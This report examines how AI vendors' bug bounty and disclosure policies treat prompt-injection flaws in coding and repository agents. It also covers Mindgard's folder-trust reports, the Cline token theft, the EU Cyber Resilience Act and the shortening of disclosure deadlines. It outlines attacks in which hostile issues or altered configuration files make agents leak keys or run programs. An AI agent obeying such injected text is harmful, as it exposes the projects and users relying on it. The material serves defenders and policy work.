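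The study's title comes from Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which separated vulnerabilities from "abuse risks". In Google's view, a vulnerability needs a fix, whereas an abuse risk often comes with a useful feature that the company should protect rather than remove. Much of the argument over prompt injection is about whether an attack is a vulnerability or an abuse risk.

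Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" vendors had policies that explained how to report AI flaws. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encouraged such reports. Another eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, excluded AI issues from their main programmes but offered a separate, unpaid channel for them. The 115 "silent" vendors accepted security reports but did not mention AI in their policies. The other 103 were "restrictive", a slightly misleading label, since 96 of them had no reporting channel at all and only seven expressly refused AI reports.

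These profiles describe vendors' written rules, and a vendor may handle reports quite differently. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, even though it was one of the silent vendors. Anthropic was one of the most encouraging but issued no advisory for the flaw Guan reported. Piao and colleagues did not submit test reports or measure how vendors treated real ones, and they could not see the rules of private programmes.

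The policies also change quickly. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025, most of them since 2023. Google opened a dedicated AI programme in October 2025, and OpenAI began paying for some prompt injections in March 2026.

### When a prompt injection counts

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI now have much the same rule for prompt injections. They pay only if the attack harms somebody other than the attacker, so getting the model to obey the wrong text is not enough by itself.

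| | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme and date | AI Vulnerability Reward Program, October 2025 | Copilot Bounty Program, revised April 2026 | Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 |
| A prompt injection counts if | It changes a victim's account or data, or leaks sensitive data | It has a security impact on a user other than the attacker | It makes a victim's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive data |
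| Reproducibility | Staff need to be able to repeat it (guidance from 2024) | It must work on the latest version | It must work at least 50% of the time |
| Examples of what is excluded | Jailbreaks | Leaks of the system prompt | Jailbreaks |
| Payment | Up to $20,000 before bonuses | $250 to $30,000 | From $250 |

Google's AI bug bounty program most likely excludes prompt injections that only change what a model writes. Its top category requires "a clear security impact", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Press reports disagree on whether prompt injections qualify. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists them among the exclusions, but OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples of qualifying bugs, and both are prompt injections. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and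 the other sends an attacker a summary of the victim's email.

Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, say Google wants users to report content problems through a feedback button inside the product, because the button records the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety staff need to diagnose the problem. They also say Google has paid more than $430,000 in total for AI flaws. Most of that money probably came from an invitation-only hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025, for which Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* records more than $400,000 in rewards. The total is therefore a poor guide to what someone reporting a flaw outside such an event can expect.

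Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* excludes prompt injections that affect only the attacker. In the November 2024 version of its severity table for AI flaws, Microsoft rated an injection "critical" if it stole another user's data or used their privileges without the victim doing anything, and "important", the next level down, if the victim had to click. If the attacker could only influence the model's output, Microsoft treated the injection as a content issue.

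By that standard, stealing a secret through a triage agent that runs on every new issue would be critical, because nobody has to do anything after the attacker opens the issue. Guan's attack on GitHub's Copilot Agent would probably have been only important, because somebody had to assign the issue. A forged "urgent" label is harder to classify, because it is only model output until a script applies it, and then the attacker has used one of the project's permissions.

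A flaw's classification also affects the award. Microsoft's severity table puts prompt injection under "inference manipulation", for which the Copilot programme normally pays at most $8,000. The maximum is $12,000 for information disclosure and $30,000 for code injection. If a report qualifies for more than one award, Microsoft pays only the highest, so documenting everything the injection makes possible can raise the payment.

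These programmes may not cover agents that run in code repositories. The Copilot programme covers Microsoft's consumer assistant, not GitHub's coding agent. OpenAI's announcement names its browser, ChatGPT Agent and "similar agentic products", which may or may not include Codex running in a workflow. SecurityWeek's list of Google products does not include Gemini CLI, and Aikido reported its Gemini CLI flaw through Google's separate programme for open-source software. Researchers should check which programme covers a product before relying on the amounts in the table.

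A flaw in a product built on another company's model can also fall outside both companies' programmes. Microsoft tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, but OpenAI's safety programme covers attacks on OpenAI's own agents. If Microsoft blamed the model for an injection that worked only in Copilot, the researcher might get no payment from either company.

### OpenAI's 50 percent rule

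Of the three, only OpenAI (2026) sets a numerical threshold. Attacker text must "reliably" hijack a victim's agent, which OpenAI defines as at least half the time.

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, published in late 2024, shows the reason for such a rule. Google said its staff sometimes couldn't reproduce a well-written report even when it came with a video. The reporter could be mistaken, the staff could be testing it wrongly, or the attack might work only once in a hundred attempts. Closely related models can also respond differently, and a flaw can disappear and come back as the company adjusts a model. An attack that works half the time almost always succeeds within a few attempts, which spares the staff most of this guesswork.

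But the threshold is a poor measure of danger, because attackers can keep trying and may need to succeed only once. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the threshold far too high for this reason. It also quotes a more flexible passage from the programme's rules, under which OpenAI accepts high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the researcher can show the result was not a fluke.

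In practice, OpenAI's threshold for how often an attack must work may exclude few attacks on repository agents, since the GitInject attacks that worked on GitHub worked in every run. A researcher whose attack works less often should report the number of successes and attempts, and explain how many times an attacker could try before anybody noticed. OpenAI would do better to apply its threshold to the chance that at least one of those tries succeeds than to the chance that a single try does.

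The programme has paid out little. According to the essay, OpenAI had rewarded six reports, and the average payment over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. The essay's preferred explanation is that OpenAI's systems are mostly robust, but it also suggests that few people may know about the programme or that OpenAI may interpret the rules narrowly. OpenAI doesn't publish the reports it rejects, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

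### Anthropic and GitHub

Anthropic runs separate bounties for jailbreaks and for security flaws. According to the essay, the top jailbreak reward in 2026 is $35,000, for a technique that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Participants must apply or be invited, and they sign a non-disclosure agreement. Stealing a key through a repository issue belongs in the security programme because it is not a jailbreak in this sense.

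Anthropic has paid much less for the known flaws in its repository agents than the maximum for its jailbreak bounty. Its payments include $3,800 for RyotaK's first findings and $100 for Guan's. A maximum isn't directly comparable with actual payments, and Anthropic set up the jailbreak bounty to test one defence, but a researcher choosing what to work on would still notice the difference.

GitHub sent AI issues to its separate channel in August 2025. Piao and colleagues quote the company as accepting some low risks as a "security/usability trade-off". It still paid Guan through its ordinary bounty after he showed that a safeguard had failed. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, last updated on 20 November 2026, refer researchers to GitHub for flaws in GitHub's products, so a report on GitHub's agent falls under GitHub's terms even though Microsoft owns the company.

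### Where to test and when to publish

Microsoft asks researchers to test Copilot from a dedicated account, with "MSOBB" in its name where possible. OpenAI requires any account used as a victim to be a test account that the researcher owns, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. For an agent that runs in a repository, the closest equivalent is a private copy of the repository that isn't linked to the original and uses the researcher's own keys.

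Microsoft promises not to take legal action over accidental or good-faith breaches of its bounty rules. Like GitHub's safe harbour, this promise does not cover tests on anyone else's systems.

The companies differ more on publication. In its 2024 guidance, Google asked researchers for reasonable notice and paid only if they gave it time to fix the flaw, but said "we buy bugs, not silence". It did not try to control what researchers published, and it often commented on their drafts. Microsoft requires researchers to keep bounty submissions confidential until it has fixed the flaw, and asks them to hold back detailed exploit code for another 30 days. It withdraws the bounty if the researcher sets a deadline for the fix at any point.

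A researcher who finds one flaw in hundreds of projects would lose the bounty by setting the vendor a firm deadline, and could break the confidentiality rule by warning the most exposed projects on the same day. Microsoft's bounty terms also set no date for publishing a flaw that the company never fixes. Researchers can opt out of the programme and give up the payment, but they should decide before submitting anything, because submitting a flaw counts as accepting the terms.

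Microsoft's restrictions suit a flaw that one company can repair on its own servers. A deadline can force Microsoft to release a patch before it finishes testing, and a leak while customers are exposed could do far more damage than a delay. But when thousands of projects have to change their own workflow files, secrecy also keeps the people who run them from learning that they need to make the change.

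Another exclusion, especially important for AI agents, is that Microsoft generally pays nothing for a flaw it addresses by updating documentation without changing the product. Google responded to Wang and colleagues in much this way, as did OpenAI to Meged. Under a rule like Microsoft's, a vendor that leaves users to protect themselves also avoids paying the person who reported the flaw.

Microsoft set a similar rule for a hacking event in February and March 2026, excluding flaws in agents that users had built with an insecure design. That is fair when the user made the mistake, but it would be less fair if the user had copied the design from the vendor's template. A researcher who finds such a case should include the template in the report.

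### Mindgard's three closed reports

In February 2026, the security company Mindgard reported the same behaviour to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, all three closed the reports without treating the behaviour as a vulnerability. Anthropic marked the report "Informative", OpenAI marked it "Informational", and Google marked it "Won't Fix", explaining that the behaviour was intended.

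When a developer first opens a project in Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI, the agent asks whether to trust the folder. If the developer agrees, the agent loads the project's configuration files, which can name programs to start automatically. Months later, an attacker might use a colleague's stolen account to change one of those files. The next time the developer downloads the latest code and opens the agent, it runs the attacker's program without asking again. The attack needs no prompt injection and doesn't depend on the model, so no one disputed that it could be reproduced.

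Anthropic said that trusting a project includes trusting its later contents, and that teams should catch malicious changes through code review. OpenAI added that people who see too many warnings start approving them without reading, and that several tools might each prompt users about the same change. Google replied that the behaviour was intentional.

The vendors have a reasonable case. The attacker must first get a change into a project that the developer already trusts. An attacker who can do that could often hide malicious code in a test or build script instead. The developer would run that script during ordinary work, and a warning about configuration files would not prevent it.

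Mindgard answers that the question on the screen doesn't explain how far the approval extends. A developer who approves a folder in January may not realise that this covers changes by a contractor who joins in July. Reviewers can also miss one altered word in a configuration file, especially if they don't know that the file starts programs. Mindgard proposes that the agent store a fingerprint of the configuration and ask for approval again only when the configuration changes. Codex already calculates such a fingerprint, so this would take OpenAI relatively little work.

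Other companies have treated the same pattern as a problem. In 2025, Cursor tied a user's approval to the name of an outside tool rather than to the command that started it. It released a fix 13 days after researchers reported the flaw, which received a CVE with a severity score of 7.2. Microsoft's VS Code editor asks users to confirm their trust again when such a tool's configuration changes. Mindgard believes developers would rarely see the extra warning because configuration files seldom change, but it offers no figures on how often they do.

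Google's April 2026 advisory covered two Gemini CLI flaws, one of which also involved trusting a folder. Nobody had approved that folder, and any stranger could supply the settings. In Mindgard's case, the developer had approved the folder and the attacker needed a way into the project. Google could therefore consistently call the flaw in its advisory a vulnerability and the behavior Mindgard reported a design choice.

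On balance, the vendors could defend their refusal to class this as a vulnerability, but not their decision to do nothing about it. A warning when a file that starts programs has changed would take little work to add, and OpenAI's concern about repeated warnings is a reason to design it carefully. Inaction is hardest to defend in Codex, because its project configuration can also change the sandbox and the rules for approving commands. A developer who trusted a project while those protections were on has not clearly agreed to let a colleague turn them off.

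### How AI-found bugs changed the programmes

During 2026, AI tools made it much easier to find software flaws and to write convincing reports about flaws that don't exist. The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties* describes three companies that responded differently.

Microsoft awarded over $20 million to 562 researchers in its latest bounty year, up from about $17 million to 344 the year before. The average per researcher fell from about $49,000 to about $36,000. Microsoft attributed the increase in awards to the growing use of AI in research, but ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* notes that the company had also widened its rules.

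Under the wider rules, Microsoft pays for critical flaws that affect its online services, even in someone else's code, provided no other bounty covers them. ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* confirms that this includes open-source code. This could help a researcher who finds a flaw in an open-source agent that a Microsoft service uses, since small projects rarely have money for bounties.

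Apple limited how many reports each researcher can submit and set a 30-day waiting period and a special request process for anyone who wants to send more. The security company Bynario reached the limit after filing 50 AI-found bugs in three weeks. It then used AI to find a serious macOS flaw, which it could not report promptly through the normal channel. Apple contacted Bynario directly and fixed the flaw, but a less visible researcher might have had to wait.

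*Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 3 May 2026) reported that Google had raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million and lowered its Chrome payments. Google now pays more for difficult exploits that AI can't yet produce and less for kinds that AI has made routine. It also wants a short, working demonstration instead of a long explanation. Google expected its total payments to rise in 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million*. ThaiCERT adds that the Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people who find flaws in open-source software, had temporarily stopped taking reports.

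The pressures behind Apple's limit and Google's new prices also make prompt-injection reports harder to handle, though neither measure was aimed at them. A single failed run proves little, because an attack may work only one time in five. But a tired reviewer with hundreds of reports waiting may not try again, and may mistake an honest report for an invented one.

AI can also produce many working versions of the same injection, as it did in the GitInject experiments. A vendor that paid for each wording would pay repeatedly for the same weakness. Google gave a similar reason in 2024 for excluding jailbreaks, saying it was hard to decide which ones were duplicates. Vendors will probably pay less for new wording and more for flaws in the software around the model, such as a permission check that lets strangers through. That would be sensible, because those are the flaws they can fix.

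Limits on volume are more worrying, because careful researchers sometimes find many related flaws. RyotaK reported about fifty ways around Claude Code's controls, and Bynario reached Apple's limit after filing about the same number of bugs. Microsoft doesn't limit the number of good reports, but it can suspend people who send large numbers that no human has checked. It also pays at most ten awards when one flaw appears in several products and needs separate fixes.

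### What to put in a report

Suppose a researcher discovers that a stranger can make the garden-seed project's triage agent post its model key in a public comment. The report should open with that result, for example "An account with no rights on the repository can obtain the project's API key." This sentence identifies an attacker, a victim and a loss, as the three programmes in the table require. If the report opens with "Prompt injection in a triage agent" instead, the vendor may reply that models are known to be vulnerable.

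To establish whose flaw it is, the researcher should include the workflow file and mark which settings are the vendor's defaults, which came from its template and which the maintainers chose. If the agent leaks the key only because the maintainers overrode a clear warning, the report should go to the project. If the vendor has built something to keep the key from the agent, the researcher should point to the documentation or code that shows this. Guan used such evidence to get his GitHub report reopened.

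To reproduce the attack, the vendor's staff need logs of the runs, the test conditions discussed earlier (such as the model and account used), and instructions that start from a fresh copy of the repository. The researcher should repeat the test on the latest version just before submitting. Microsoft's standard award for reporting a critical flaw is $5,000 if the report is complete and $500 if it is not.

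If the researcher has found several wordings or methods that extract the key, one report explaining their shared cause is usually more useful than a separate report for each. The report should also suggest a change to the software, such as keeping the key in a separate process, rather than another warning in the prompt. If AI helped find the flaw or write the report, a person should check every claim. Some vendors also require researchers to disclose that they used AI.

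Microsoft will review a rejected report once more if the researcher asks within 30 days and explains what was wrong with the decision. The most useful new evidence would be a demonstration of greater harm, a higher count of successful runs, or proof that the attack gets past a protection the vendor meant to provide.

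## Law, standards and the timing of publication

The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law on the security of hardware and software. Since 11 September 2026, it has required companies that sell software in the European Union to report certain flaws and incidents to the authorities within 24 hours. This requirement applies regardless of which reports a vendor chooses to pay for. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page confirms that it took effect on the planned date.

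### What the Act requires

Under the Act, a company that makes only software can be a manufacturer. Manufacturers must report a vulnerability in their product once they learn that attackers are exploiting it. They must also report severe incidents that affect the product's security.

*Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists the deadlines. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix or other mitigation becoming available, and the final report on an incident is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The reports go to ENISA and a national response team, not to the public, but the Act also requires the manufacturer to tell affected users what has happened and how to protect themselves.

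The time limit starts when the manufacturer learns of an attack, not when a researcher privately reports a successful test, so Guan's reports to Anthropic, Google and GitHub would not have triggered this duty.

More duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will need a coordinated disclosure policy, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*. When they release a security update, they must also publish a description of the flaw it fixes, its severity and what users should do. They may delay publication only in justified cases, until users have had a chance to install the update. This publication requirement could end most silent fixes in products that the Act covers.

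From the same date, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product must tell the component's maker or maintainer and share any fix it has written. If a company sold a code editor with Gemini CLI built in and found that the agent ignored its list of permitted commands, it would have to tell Google.

The garden-seed project differs because it uses an agent to sort its issues but doesn't ship the agent to anyone. The agent is a tool rather than a component, so the duty probably wouldn't apply even if the project sold its program. The duty also covers only reports from a product's manufacturer to a component's maker. Wang and colleagues faced the opposite problem of getting a warning from the maker of an action or template to hundreds of projects that used it.

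The Act's rules for open-source software depend on who supplies it and why. The Act doesn't cover a volunteer who publishes a program without any commercial activity. A company that makes money from its open-source program counts as an ordinary manufacturer. Foundations and similar bodies that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use are "stewards", with lighter duties and no fines. Stewards must report from 11 December 2027, but only to the extent that they take part in developing the product.

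### Does a hijacked agent count?

The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. If a prompt injection can make an agent leak a key, that flaw seems to fit easily. The definition has no exception for known limitations or for flaws that nobody can fully repair.

This reading is too broad because it covers almost every product that contains a language model. From December 2027, manufacturers must also sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and no maker of an agent could meet that requirement if the model's general tendency to follow injected text counted as one. A more workable reading would count a flaw as a vulnerability only when the software around the model let injected text reach something that the manufacturer could have kept from it. On that reading, the unprotected file-reading tool that Microsoft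 found in Claude Code was a vulnerability, but a model's bad summary of a hostile issue usually isn't. The Act doesn't make this distinction, so regulators and courts may have to.

The reporting duty is narrower and applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability in a system without the owner's permission. Aikido's test on its own copy of Gemini CLI would not trigger it. The injection on the documentation fork would trigger it only if the fork belonged to somebody other than the actor. The attempt by hackerbot-claw to hijack Claude would not trigger it, because the model refused and no exploitation occurred.

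In Cline's case the injection probably succeeded, but the main weakness was in the settings of a repository workflow, which was not part of the program Cline distributed. Anthropic could say that its action had worked as documented. A prompt injection may therefore have led to the theft of a publishing token without anyone having an exploited vulnerability to report.

The altered release would be easier to classify. One of the Act's examples of a severe incident is an attacker getting malicious code into the channel a manufacturer uses to send out updates. OpenClaw was a legitimate program, but whoever added it could have added malicious code instead. If the duty had applied in February 2026, and Cline was supplying its program commercially in the EU, Cline would probably have had to send a warning by the next day.

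It is less clear whether the Act covers hosted agents. The Act covers remote processing that a product needs in order to work, but not online services in general. Claude Code and Gemini CLI are programs that people download, whereas GitHub's Copilot Agent runs on GitHub's servers, so GitHub has a better argument that the Act doesn't cover its agent.

### When several parties have to act

The Act's reporting rules do little to help a vendor and several hundred projects agree on who does what, so researchers and vendors rely on voluntary standards for that.

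ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, covers how vendors should receive reports and publish advisories. It sets no fixed number of days before publication. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how vendors should handle reports internally.

FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, has published guidelines for flaws that involve several parties. The guidelines distinguish upstream suppliers from the downstream vendors that build on their work. FIRST advises all parties to establish contacts before an emergency, agree on a publication date, keep one another informed and be ready to respond quickly if the details get out early. They can bring in a neutral coordinator if they can't manage this themselves.

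This would suit the flaw Guan found in agents from three large companies, which all have security staff. It suits copied workflows much less well, because the parties can't invite people they don't know about.

CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, takes on cases like these. Its *CVD Guide* counts configuration changes, as well as patches, as ways to repair a vulnerable system, which matters for agentic workflows. If CERT/CC accepts a report, it tries to contact the vendor and plans to publish after an embargo, during which everyone involved keeps the flaw secret. If the vendor replies, CERT/CC works with it on a fix where necessary and helps notify downstream vendors.

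CERT/CC used to spend more of its time relaying messages between the parties. According to its *General Policy Questions*, it moved to a shared online space where they can talk directly because this is faster and should garble less information. But one careless participant can leak what everyone has contributed.

A coordinator is especially useful for agent flaws because it has no stake in whether the vendor or the project is to blame. It can bring both into the same discussion and ask each to change what it controls. A researcher who writes to them separately may find that each blames the other.

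### A reporting system for AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, meaning models that many companies put to many uses. It makes three main recommendations. First, researchers should use a standard report form and follow shared rules of conduct. Second, AI providers should accept reports about a wide range of flaws, including safety problems that aren't security bugs, and should protect the people who report them from legal action. Third, the field should have a way to send one report to all the providers and other parties it may concern.

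The last idea fits prompt injection best. Guan and his collaborators had to report one pattern to three vendors through separate channels, and each vendor judged it by its own rules. With a shared channel, the vendors would at least have known they had the same problem, and makers of similar agents could have checked their own products.

The industry has adopted only parts of this. Piao and colleagues found that few vendors explain how they handle AI reports. Most public AI incidents in their study concerned harmful or misleading content, while vendors' policies focused on technical flaws. The wide range of reports that Longpre and colleagues wanted is therefore still uncommon. Shared routing seems to have made less progress than legal protection. *Policy Pulse* (May 2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, argued that existing intake forms, severity scores and timelines were not designed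 for a single model flaw that could affect hundreds of millions of downstream users.

### What protects a tester

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal law against hacking in the United States. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to bring charges under it for good-faith security research. The department defines this as testing a computer solely to find or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security. *Policy Pulse* reported that the policy was still in force and unchanged in February 2026.

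But the policy is an instruction to federal prosecutors. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or other countries, and it doesn't stop a company from suing.

A company can give up its own right to sue. Companies that adopt HackerOne's standard safe harbour for AI research treat good-faith testing as authorised. CPO Magazine reports that the US agencies CISA and NSA, with agencies from Japan and the Netherlands, have issued guidance on disclosure programmes. The agencies want suppliers to promise researchers that they won't take legal action. According to SecureWorld's *Cybersecurity Agencies Standardize Guidance for Vulnerability Disclosure*, they also want suppliers to defend researchers who are sued by third parties.

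None of this covers a third party's repository, even if the vendor has authorised tests of its agent. If a researcher got the triage agent in the seed project's live repository to post a harmless word, the maintainers could complain to the police or sue. A federal prosecutor would probably decline such a mild case, but that would be at the prosecutor's discretion.

National rules can also conflict with the need to tell several parties about a flaw. HackerOne's policy map describes a French safe harbour for people who report a flaw in good faith and only to ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency. A researcher who also had to warn a vendor and 85 projects might lose that protection.

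### Deadlines, old and new

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC by default publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It may move the date if attackers are already using the flaw, if the flaw is especially serious or trivial, or if the repair requires changing an established standard. It also negotiates dates with vendors.

Many other researchers allow vendors 90 days, a norm established partly by Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products. Under the team's *90+30 policy*, a vendor had 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor met the deadline, the team waited another 30 days before publishing the details so that users could install the patch.

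On 13 November 2026 Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days. It now publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it to the vendor, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that the period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028.

Three days later Anthropic announced shorter deadlines for flaws it finds in other people's software. For reports made from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If a maintainer hasn't replied after 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator. The policy generally doesn't cover flaws outsiders report to Anthropic, so it doesn't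 commit the company to fixing its own agents that quickly.

Project Zero uses the same deadline for every flaw, because severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. That rule is better for prompt injection, where severity is often disputed. Under Anthropic's new policy, the Claude Code flaw that Meged found would have had a 45-day deadline based on Anthropic's own score of 6.0, but a 30-day deadline based on the US National Vulnerability Database's score of 9.1.

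### The Cline report against the calendar

Khan reported Cline's flaw on 1 January 2026. The table compares what followed with the deadlines above, including those that had not yet been adopted.

| Days after the report | Date in 2026 | Event or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 January | Anthropic's 2027 policy would bring in an outside coordinator |
| 27 | 28 January | An attacker opens a malicious issue on Cline's live repository |
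| 30 | 31 January | Anthropic's 2027 deadline for serious flaws; Project Zero's from 2028 |
| 39 | 9 February | Khan publishes |
| 45 | 15 February | CERT/CC's deadline |
| 47 | 17 February | Somebody publishes the altered release |
| 60 | 2 March | Project Zero's deadline from February 2027 |
| 90 | 1 April | The common 90-day deadline |

Khan published after 39 days, before both CERT/CC's 45-day deadline and the common 90-day one. But CERT/CC also lists reasons to publish early, including evidence of active exploitation and a vendor that doesn't respond. By early February, Khan had gone five weeks without a reply, and a series of Cline's release jobs had failed suspiciously. Under Project Zero's rules at the time, evidence of real attacks shortened the deadline to seven days. Seven days from the failed jobs of 31 January to 3 February would be 7 to 10 February. His timing was therefore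 ordinary by the standards of professional coordinators.

If he had waited until day 45, whoever stole the credentials could have used all of them for six more days. If he had waited until day 90, Cline's users would have had no public explanation of the flaw until six weeks after the altered release.

The attacker arrived on day 27, before even the new 30-day deadlines would have expired. The only step in the table that might have helped is contacting a coordinator on day 15. A coordinator with established contacts might have reached somebody at Cline, or gone to Anthropic, in the 12 days that remained. This might also have failed, since Cline was not reading its security mail. Still, after two weeks of silence, asking for help seems better than continuing to send messages to the same company.

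### How soon attackers arrive

In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language, wrote that his website was receiving probes within about ten minutes of developers sharing a security patch for discussion. The probes looked for the kind of flaw that the patch fixed (*Just a rumour of a bug is enough to find a security exploit these days*, quoted in Willison, 2026). Maintainers normally discuss such a patch for a few days, and Madhavapeddy considers a release within a week or two reasonable.

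This is one maintainer's observation of one website. The probes were attempts to reach files outside the permitted folder. Automated scanners try this on public websites all the time, so some probes may have been a coincidence. A probe also doesn't mean that an attack succeeded.

Madhavapeddy's second finding is stronger evidence. In a passage quoted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), he says his AI agents found the exploit when he told them only roughly what the flaw was about. He could have used it well before the patch was public.

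Something similar happened with two critical flaws in PHP, the language behind a large share of the world's websites. Dan Lorenc, whose company helped test the fixes, describes it in thezvi's *The Hackening*. One of the original researchers told the company on a Friday in October that something was coming in PHP. That night the company found the same flaw by simply asking an AI model to find bad vulnerabilities. Amazon reported attacks from 17 October, four days before the planned release.

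Details leaked before that release, so the maintainers had to bring it forward. Ondřej Surý, who prepares PHP packages for two Linux systems, told The Indian Express (*Who keeps the internet running*) that keeping to the schedule was no longer safe because people had started using AI to search for the flaws as soon as they knew some details. Japan's Finance Ministry, the Port of Rotterdam and others took services offline as a precaution.

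Embargoes also fail in more familiar ways. In May 2026 a researcher noticed a public change that fixed a secret flaw in the Linux kernel and published what he had worked out from it (Jericho, *vulnerability embargos are dead*, 2026). In November the security firm Calif published details of a serious Java flaw early because they had leaked, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Oracle released fixes that afternoon.

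Some maintainers would do more than shorten embargoes. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, writes that the processes of the large open-source projects he coordinates are "bursting at the seams" with reports. In another message in the same discussion, he says he is tempted to assume that others can easily find any flaw a language model found, and to stop handling such flaws in secret.

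### The case against a shorter wait

Vendors whom Project Zero consulted warned that a sudden change would expose flaws before vendors had learned to fix them faster. They also feared having to put Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones. Project Zero accepted part of this argument, so the 30-day deadline doesn't start until 2028. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins was blunter, predicting in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up".

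Thirty days can be tight for a volunteer project such as PHP. According to a timeline that Willison reproduces, the security company Wiz reported the flaws on 24 August, and PHP acknowledged them on 21 September. A 30-day deadline would have expired two days later. PHP did not have a coordinated fix ready until 21 October, 58 days after the report. Publishing in September would have given attackers a description of two critical flaws with no patch available, but somebody else found the flaws during the wait.

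CVE identifiers are also taking longer to get. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, received more than 40 security reports in a month, compared with about 20 in the project's first ten years. He found that GitHub was taking three to four weeks to assign a CVE, up from two or three days. At that speed, a maintainer who requests an identifier only when the fix is ready will miss a 30-day deadline, so it makes sense to request one on the first day.

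### Short deadlines for flaws with many owners

For flaws in AI agents, most of these objections apply more to the projects than to the vendors. Google and Anthropic fixed the flaws that Aikido, Lisichkin and Microsoft reported in four to eight days. These are some of the best-documented cases and may be faster than average, but they suggest that a large vendor can fix such flaws within 30 days.

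No reasonable deadline is long enough for every project. PraisonAI took 127 days to deal with one report, and many maintainers never answered Wang and colleagues, so waiting for every project would mean never publishing. Under its new policy, Anthropic aims to give "every maintainer" the necessary information before publication when a pattern affects many projects at once. That is a good aim when someone has a list of the maintainers, but no one has a list of the maintainers who copied a workflow template.

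So the deadline should depend on what the vendor needs in order to change its action and its defaults, and the public warning should come out at the same time. A longer embargo would mostly keep the slower projects uninformed. This supports the order of notice suggested earlier for Wang and colleagues' findings.

Flaws that need several rounds of repair, like those Meged found in Claude Code, are an exception because a fixed 30 days could run out between the first repair and the second. Anthropic's own policy would allow a 14-day extension, while Project Zero has abolished its grace period. A short extension seems right if the finder already has a working bypass and the vendor is fixing it.

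Researchers can publish a warning without publishing every detail of a flaw. After the PHP leak, the internet company Akamai criticised researchers and vendors for racing to reproduce the flaw in public. Hackaday sums up Akamai's advice as "protect first, publish second", which means sending out detection rules and telling customers privately before writing the blog post. For agentic workflows, the equivalent is to publish the dangerous settings but withhold the payload.

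Madhavapeddy's experience suggests that this precaution is less valuable than it used to be, because an attacker's AI agent may be able to write a payload from the list of settings. The precaution would still give the projects perhaps a few hours, long enough for an attentive maintainer to switch off a triage workflow.
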